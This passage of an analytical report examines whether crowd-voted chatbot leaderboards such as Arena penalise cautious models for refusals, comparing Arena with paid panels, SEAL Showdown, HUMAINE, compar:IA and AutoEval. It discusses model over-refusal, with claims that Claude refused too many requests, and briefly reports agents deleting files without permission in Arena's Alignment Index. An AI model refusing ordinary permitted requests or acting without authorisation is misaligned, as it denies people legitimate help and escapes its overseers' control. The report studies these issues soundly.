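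LMSYS also tested whether repeated prompts or very active voters explained the result. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates, and removing them changed Llama 3's win rate against each rival by at most 1.4 percentage points. The largest change was against the rival it had faced least often, where chance alone could easily produce a change of that size. Giving every voter equal weight moved Llama 3's win rate from 54.1% to 54.3% and Claude 3 Opus's from 61.9% to 62.1%.

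The second result is reassuring, given how many votes the most active visitors cast. But it compares Arena's heavy users with its occasional ones. If both groups send more boundary tests than the general public, equal weights won't show that. LMSYS didn't count refusals in this analysis either.

### The dispute over GPT-4o mini and Claude

Refusals became part of the argument a few months later, when OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked near the top. Many people who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for demanding work found this hard to believe. LMSYS responded by publishing a selection of the battles so people could see what voters had seen.

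The AI researcher Nathan Lambert read through them, especially those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the Interconnects article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*. He gave two explanations. GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, and Claude "refuses a tad too many requests". He thinks Arena's ranking reflects certain styles and willingness to comply more than the ability to do very hard tasks.

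Lambert gave examples of both but no counts, so we can't tell from his reading how many points either was worth. He also considered it a major boost that openly released models can run on Arena without the safety filter that developers often put in front of a model in their own products. A leaderboard visitor may then get an answer where a customer of the finished product would get a refusal.

### A ranking without refusals

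A more direct test would be a view of the leaderboard that excludes every battle in which a model refused. Arena logged many new categories, filters and corrections between July 2025 and October 2026, but no view of this kind. It could make one, because its earlier vote log, which Chen and colleagues used to study voters' rising standards, marks votes in which a model refused. Arena has already adjusted for something else that voters can misjudge, by introducing a ranking based on factual accuracy as well as preference.

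A view that removes all refusals would overcorrect if people read it as the ranking ordinary users would produce. For example, a model might refuse in 5% of Arena's battles but in only 2.5% of ordinary conversations, and score 0.04 when it refuses. It would lose 16 points on Arena, 8 of them because of Arena's unusual mix of requests. Removing all refusals would restore all 16 points, including the 8 it would also lose with ordinary users.

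It could also reward a model for refusing questions it was likely to get wrong, since those battles would drop out of its record. The change in a model's rank between the two views would still give an upper limit on how far refusals had lowered it.

### Style as a rival explanation

Claude's supporters had another reason to distrust the ranking, unrelated to refusals. At the end of April 2025, Willison wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he preferred for daily use, was in 20th place and rarely made the top ten. Its plain manner may partly explain its low rank.

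That month, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the site's method of adjusting for style. The method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model for each feature of an answer, such as its length or its use of bold text, and estimates how much each feature helps together with each model's strength. The adjusted score is what a model would be expected to get if all answers had the same style. The new version added the number of emojis and the tone, which an AI model rated on five levels from very negative to very positive.

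With these adjustments, Claude 3.7 rose noticeably, while Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. Length had more than five times the effect of any other feature. Very positive answers also did well, beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that these findings are observational, so cheerful answers may have won partly because they were better.

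In a result relevant to boundary tests, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers suspect that requests such as "Roast me" explain this, because visitors who ask for insults vote for the model that provides them. A cautious model that deflects such a request loses the vote, although few people would call the request dangerous.

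Refusals may also explain part of Claude's rise. They are usually short, and an AI model would probably rate the tone of many as neutral or negative, so adjusting for length and tone may restore some of the points lost to refusals as well as those lost to dry prose. Style probably accounts for more of the rise, because it affects nearly every battle and refusals affect a few in a hundred. Pasch still found a large refusal penalty after adjusting for length, so the penalty isn't just for short answers. A calculation with separate terms for style and refusals could estimate how many points a model loses to each.

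### Reweighting by type of prompt

If the mix of prompts is the problem, the obvious remedy is to change how much each type of prompt counts. Arena already reweights battles by how often the models appear, and the same calculation would work for types of prompt.

In an invented example, a cautious model and a permissive one meet in 1,000 battles on Arena. The cautious model wins 51% of the 900 battles over everyday requests and 20% of the 100 over boundary tests. Boundary tests make up only 2% of ordinary users' requests, so to match that mix, each vote on a boundary test should count as 2/10, or 0.2 votes, and each vote on an everyday request as 98/90, or about 1.09.

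| Type of prompt | Votes | Cautious model's wins | Weight | Weighted votes | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 900 | 459 | 1.09 | 980 | 499.8 |
| Boundary tests | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 479 | | 1,000 | 503.8 |

With the judgments of individual answers unchanged, reweighting raises the cautious model's win rate from 47.9% to 50.4% and moves it from 15 rating points behind to 3 ahead.

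Arena's category rankings suggest how much reweighting could change real scores. On 22 November 2026, a third of the votes in the text ranking were on prompts that Arena (2026) classed as software and IT services. Gemini 4 Carbon led the second-placed model by 7 points overall, but by 1 point on those prompts. If the runner-up is the same model in both rankings, Gemini's lead on all other prompts must be about 10 points. Reducing software to a twentieth of the votes, closer to its share of ChatGPT messages, would then widen the overall lead to between 9 and 10 points.

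Caoui could reweight by topic because OpenAI had published the topics of ChatGPT messages, but there is no comparable breakdown to use as a target for boundary tests. Reweighting also requires sorting the prompts into groups, and any prompt that a classifier misplaces gets the wrong weight.

Even if requests are sorted perfectly and the target mix is known, reweighting doesn't change the votes within each type. Suppose that Arena's voters like lively answers more than other people do, and that ordinary users would prefer the cautious model on 55% of everyday requests, rather than the 51% in Arena's votes. The model's lead among ordinary users would be 30 points, but reweighting would still give a lead of only 3.

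The same problem arises when two groups send different prompts of the same type. A hobbyist's boundary test on Arena may be a pasted copy of a famous jailbreak, while an ordinary user's may be a nervous question about whether the model will discuss a medical problem. Finer categories would help, but each would contain fewer votes, and votes with large weights make the scores less certain.

### Automatic votes

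On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional score before people have voted and updates it once enough human votes arrive. Arena trained AutoEval's reward model, which scores each answer numerically, on millions of past votes so that it would give higher scores to the kinds of answers voters had preferred.

To rate a new model, AutoEval samples real prompts from the site, each with a pair of answers. It replaces one answer with the new model's, has the reward model score the new pair, and converts the difference in scores into a probability that a voter would pick each answer. These simulated votes then go into the usual calculation with the human votes on other models.

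In a test on models released after its training data ended in April 2026, AutoEval had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. It picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. An effect of 4 to 8 points is smaller than either gap.

This close agreement is not independent evidence that the ranking represents ordinary users, because AutoEval takes its prompts from Arena's traffic and its preferences from Arena's voters. If Arena's traffic has an excess of boundary tests or its voters dislike refusals, AutoEval should have the same bias. It probably treats refusals differently from the general-purpose AI judges in Pasch's study, which rated ethical refusals more favourably than the voters did.

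With AutoEval, Arena chooses the prompts, which it can't do with live voting. Arena mentions this as a way to test models on particular subjects. It could also run AutoEval on a sample of everyday requests, which would correct the mix without waiting for a different crowd. The simulated voters would still have the tastes of the people who trained them.

### Scoring what agents do

Arena's Alignment Index is based on agent sessions rather than votes between two answers. For the launch on 8 October 2026, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found failures such as deleting files without permission. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations generally did better than older ones.

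For its agent rankings, Arena picks a model at random for each session, records what happens and compares the model's average result with a baseline, as it explained when it launched the first of these rankings in June. Over many sessions, every model should receive a similar mix of tasks, as in battles. But Arena's visitors still choose the tasks. In one week, writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of agent tasks.

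The general agent ranking still counts users' reactions. At its launch, it included whether people approved of the result and whether they praised it or complained, so a refusal could lower a model's score there much as it does in a battle. The measure of unauthorised actions depends on what the agent did, not on whether the user liked it. An agent that declines a task does not delete files without permission, so the caution that loses votes in chat should do little harm on that measure.

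## What recruited participants prefer: experiments and panels

Arena's votes can't show whether people who never visit a leaderboard dislike refusals as much as its voters do. To find out what such people prefer, researchers have paid participants to rate chatbots' answers, and other organisations have built comparison sites with different users. Paid participants also choose to take part, but they sign up to earn money, so they have less reason to try out new models or test their limits.

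### Assigned questions and assigned refusals

The most direct experiment on refusals is *Let Them Down Easy!* The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, the paid-study website that Zou also used. Each participant tried four mock chatbots, one for each kind of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, they picked two of five topics and received a ready-made question on each, one with a harmless motive for asking it and the other with a harmful motive. For instance, a participant who picked classic jokes asked for some that had stood the test of time, either as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or as someone hoping to offend particular groups. Each participant rated eight answers, for a total of 3,840.

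GPT-4o had written five answers to every question in advance. A flat refusal only declined, an explained refusal also gave a reason, and a redirection declined but offered safer information on a related subject. Partial compliance gave general information without specifics and didn't mention holding anything back. Full compliance answered the question. In one group of participants, questions with a harmless motive got full answers and those with a harmful motive got one of the other four. The other group saw the reverse.

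Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the published results give these averages:

| Answer | Helpful | Ethically appropriate | Satisfied | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Redirection | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Explained refusal | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

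Giving a reason for refusing reduced negative perceptions a little, but partial compliance reduced them far more. The researchers report that partial compliance cut negative perceptions by over half compared with a flat refusal, but this figure compares increases over a full answer. Frustration rose by 2.85 points after a flat refusal and by 1.11 after partial compliance, a 61% smaller increase. The overall level of frustration was only about a third lower after partial compliance than after a flat refusal.

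The researchers also conclude that participants' motives hardly mattered. The type of answer explained 22% of the variation in how appropriate participants found it, and the motive explained 0.04%. But motive had opposite effects on the ratings of refusals and full answers, and these effects nearly cancel out on average. Adding up the coefficients in the paper's most detailed regression gives a flat refusal an average rating of 3.1 from participants with a harmless motive and 4.1 from those with a harmful one. For full answers, the averages were 6.1 and 5.8.

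People therefore minded a flat refusal more when they had a good reason to ask. The paper states the opposite, that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals, because it interprets some of the coefficients separately. One of these is for whether the answer suited the motive, but in this design the answer and the motive together determine that, so the coefficients can't be separated and only their sums can be interpreted. The corrected result fits the recorded votes, in which refusals did slightly better on flagged prompts, and Kireyev's finding that a refusal put off fewer GPT-4o users in a sample of risky conversations.

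The experiment shows that people who test chatbots aren't the only ones who dislike refusals. These participants were there to earn $12 an hour, and most presumably had no interest in breaking a chatbot's rules. The strength of their dislike is less certain. They didn't need the answers, so a refusal did them no harm, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in their roles. On the other hand, the questions were worded so innocently that any refusal would look absurd. One was "How do vaccines work?", which few chatbots would refuse to answer.

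The study can't show how often ordinary users run into refusals, because the researchers chose the questions and decided which ones the chatbot would refuse. It also can't show how people would judge a refusal next to another chatbot's full answer, because each participant saw one answer at a time.

### A paid panel with its own questions

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific in November and December 2023. The participants wrote their own prompts and had 8,011 conversations with 21 models. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), only the British and American samples, of 300 people each, were meant to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Even these samples were somewhat skewed, and the researchers could only partly correct this.

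The researchers asked each participant to hold two conversations of each of three types. In unguided conversations, participants could write about anything. In values-guided ones, they wrote about something important to them, such as work, religion or family. In controversy-guided ones, they picked a subject on which people in their community would disagree. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100.

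Although a third of the conversations were meant to be controversial, Kirk and colleagues found toxic content in only 0.06% of the data, whereas 3% of requests in Arena's early battles were flagged. The two measures may not be the same, and people may behave better than usual when a university is paying them and they have just filled in a long survey about themselves. Still, the gap is large enough that paid participants probably do send fewer sexual and hostile requests than Arena's visitors did.

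To see whether participants disliked refusals, the researchers searched the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". In a regression that adjusted for length and formatting, answers with such a phrase scored 9 points lower out of 100, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The drop is clear but not enormous, since answers with line breaks scored nearly 11 points lower. The list of phrases also included "I don't hold personal opinions", so some answers counted as refusals came from chatbots that wouldn't take sides on a question such as abortion. The regression didn't adjust for which model wrote the answer, so part of the 9 points could be due to other weaknesses of the models that refused.

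Another figure doesn't by itself show that participants dislike refusals. At least one model refused in 9% of conversations, and in 73% of those, participants gave their highest rating to a model that hadn't refused. But if one of four models refuses and the participant chooses at random, there is a 75% chance that they choose a model that didn't refuse. The 73% is evidence of dislike only if two or more models often refused together, which would lower the rate expected by chance.

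PRISM's ranking also differed from Arena's. Kirk and colleagues compared the 14 models in both datasets, drawing 80 battles per pair of models from each dataset so that every pair had equal weight. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr-7B did better. The paid panel therefore favoured proprietary models less than Arena's visitors did. Proprietary models generally refuse more, so one might expect the reverse if Arena's visitors were the main reason that cautious models lost votes.

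PRISM is not a sample of everyday use either. Two-thirds of its conversations were about values or controversies, on which cautious models are likely to hold back. The researchers also told every model to keep its answers to 50 words or fewer, which may have removed an advantage that GPT models had on Arena. Only 9,804 of Arena's battles took place in the same month as PRISM, which the researchers considered too few for a fair comparison.

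### Comparisons in the middle of a conversation

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes and only occasionally compare answers probably send more typical prompts than people who visit a site to compare models. Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, built a leaderboard on this idea. The company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which registered users talk to a model of their choice and can switch at any time. The application occasionally offers a comparison. If the user accepts, it shows two answers without naming the models, one from the model they were using and one from a rival. The user can choose either answer or rate both good or both bad, and then continues the conversation.

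Showdown's users can decline a comparison only before they see the answers, so a model's refusal to answer can't affect who agrees to compare. On Arena, visitors can read both answers and leave without voting. But Showdown's users choose the model they start with. If some pick a permissive model for risky requests, the other model receives requests that its own users might not have sent. Arena has had the same problem since it began turning some direct chats into battles.

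Votes on Showdown are spread across many participants. About 60% took part in three or fewer battles, and participants with fewer than 20 battles accounted for 95.3% of the total. On Arena, the most active 1% of addresses cast 22% of the votes in the log that Chen and colleagues studied.

Those users are not a cross-section of the public, however. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. About a third are in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Scale AI says 88.6% have a college degree and 56.6% have an advanced or professional degree, but its own definitions don't support either figure. The "college" group includes people who are still studying, and the "professional" group includes people with only a bachelor's degree and a professional job. Scale AI inferred education from users' résumés, which suggests that many of them had applied to the company for work.

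Coding makes up 12.4% of Showdown's prompts and reasoning 4.0%. Most of the rest are questions, small talk and requests to write something. The coding share is about half the share LMArena reported for its battles in mid-2025 and three times ChatGPT's. The three shares come from different classifiers, but their order is what we would expect if Showdown's users were more typical than Arena's visitors and less typical than ChatGPT's users.

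Scale AI's classifier also has a category for adversarial prompts that lead to an unsafe response. Its example is a request for ways to hack into a boss's computer. The company doesn't discuss how common these prompts are or how often models refused them. The category also wouldn't include polite tests of a model's boundaries.

In the Showdown ranking of 20 September 2025, GPT-5 Chat came first among 13 entries, followed by Claude Opus 4.1. Four of the top six were versions of Claude. This result is hard to compare with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 20th place on Arena that April, because the Claude models had changed and Arena listed far more rivals. The Showdown ranking also adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Without these adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked first instead of fourth.

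A fair test of Arena's crowd would compare rankings of the same models on the same date with the same adjustments. Scale AI doesn't publish such a comparison, and it won't give outsiders the votes behind its ranking. It also has a commercial interest in the result. Its policy is to wait at least 60 days before giving outside parties data similar to the ranking data, and that similar data could become more valuable if developers take the leaderboard seriously.

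### A balanced panel and a site for classrooms

Prolific has built a leaderboard called HUMAINE using the people it recruits for studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States who compared 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which charges organisations for access to its participants and so benefits if people come to distrust volunteer votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a larger version of the data, with 174,000 votes on 33 models.

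The researchers recruited separate groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation and weighted the results to match census data. Participants chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once and then said which was better overall and on four specific qualities. This resembles an Arena battle, except that Prolific chose the voters and each vote was based on a longer conversation.

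Their requests were very different from those on Arena. An AI model classed 71.5% of the conversations as seeking information, 10.5% as personal advice and only 2.4% as technical assistance. The most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking. The requests also differed from everyday use, where about a quarter of ChatGPT messages ask for help with writing. Someone paid to chat for 15 minutes with no task in mind will probably ask about a subject they find interesting.

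Refusals seem to have been rare, since the AI model judged that 92.6% of the conversations achieved their purpose. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked to choose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues think these qualities often don't come up when people choose their own topics.

The study's design may partly explain this. Another AI model monitored each conversation for low effort and attempts to manipulate the system, and participants were removed from the study after three warnings. Fewer than 1.6% were removed, but the warnings could have discouraged others from trying a jailbreak.

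Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE, as it did on Showdown before the adjustments for style. Petrova and colleagues don't compare their ranking with Arena's, only with a set of automated tests, on which Gemini came 13th. They also don't separate refusals from other answers in their main results. HUMAINE therefore can't show whether cautious models do better with a balanced panel.

The French government's site, compar:IA, is closer to Arena in design. Anyone can use it without an account, and it collects no personal details, so its team can't weight the votes to match the French population. But some of its users didn't seek it out. According to *compar:IA*, schools and universities use the site widely, and Pix, a national service that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added it to its AI course. The team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it that way in 2026.

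Classroom use seems to influence what people ask. Science and technology account for 17.7% of the topic labels and education for 14.3%. The site also warns visitors that it may publish their prompts, which the team believes makes them reluctant to enter confidential or work-related questions. The warning might also deter people from asking for erotica, as might having a teacher in the room.

The site has published a ranking since November 2025 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The team describes the ranking as indicative and gives no figures on refusals. In some battles, visitors choose the two models themselves. Of the votes with a winner that *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed, 19% came from these battles and 72% from randomly drawn pairs. The conversations are public, so a researcher could use the random battles to compare the site's refusals with Arena's.

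### Experts and Arena's own prompts

Arena's organisers have also compared their voters' judgement with that of experts. For their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without knowing which model had written which answer, experts checked facts with a search engine and picked the better answer. They agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time, almost as often as two experts agreed with each other (79% to 90%).

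This is good evidence that most votes aren't careless, although the gap between the models was wide enough to make many of the choices easy. It doesn't show whether the prompts are representative, because the experts judged prompts that Arena's visitors had sent. Suppose that 10% of those prompts are about picking locks, compared with only 2% of ordinary requests, and that experts and visitors all prefer an answer to a refusal. They would agree perfectly on the lock-picking prompts, but the ranking would still give lock-picking five times the weight it should have.

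Experts' preferences are not a substitute for those of ordinary users, because someone who spends several minutes checking an answer may not prefer the same one as someone who wants a quick recipe.

### Who, what and how

HUMAINE provides the clearest evidence that it matters who votes. A model's rank among one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, about twice as much as for ethnicity or political affiliation. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth among the same age groups. A leaderboard with mostly young voters could therefore produce a different ranking. But participants chose their own topics, so older people may have judged similar answers differently or asked about different things.

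In the PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between personal characteristics and topics were statistically significant after accounting for the type of conversation, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for example. People from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions, such as whether God exists, but rated the answers differently. So voters' backgrounds can affect both what they ask and how they judge the answers, though neither result is specific to refusals.

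PRISM shows that the type of request can change a ranking even when the same people vote. Zephyr-7B did well in controversy-guided conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. This supports the idea that a crowd drawn to provocative subjects will favour some models over others, but it doesn't show that Arena has such a crowd. Participants in PRISM and HUMAINE seem to have sent few hostile requests, but both groups knew that researchers were collecting their conversations, so their requests are a poor guide to what people ask in private.

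The evidence is strongest on how people judge refusals. Paid participants disliked them in *Let Them Down Easy!*, where the researchers assigned the questions, and rated them lower in PRISM, where participants wrote their own. Ordinary users would therefore probably penalise a cautious model for refusing. The studies used different scales and different refusals, so they can't show whether ordinary users would penalise it as heavily as Arena's voters do. Researchers could test this by showing a balanced panel the battles from Pasch's study in which one model refused, and comparing the panel's choices with the recorded votes.
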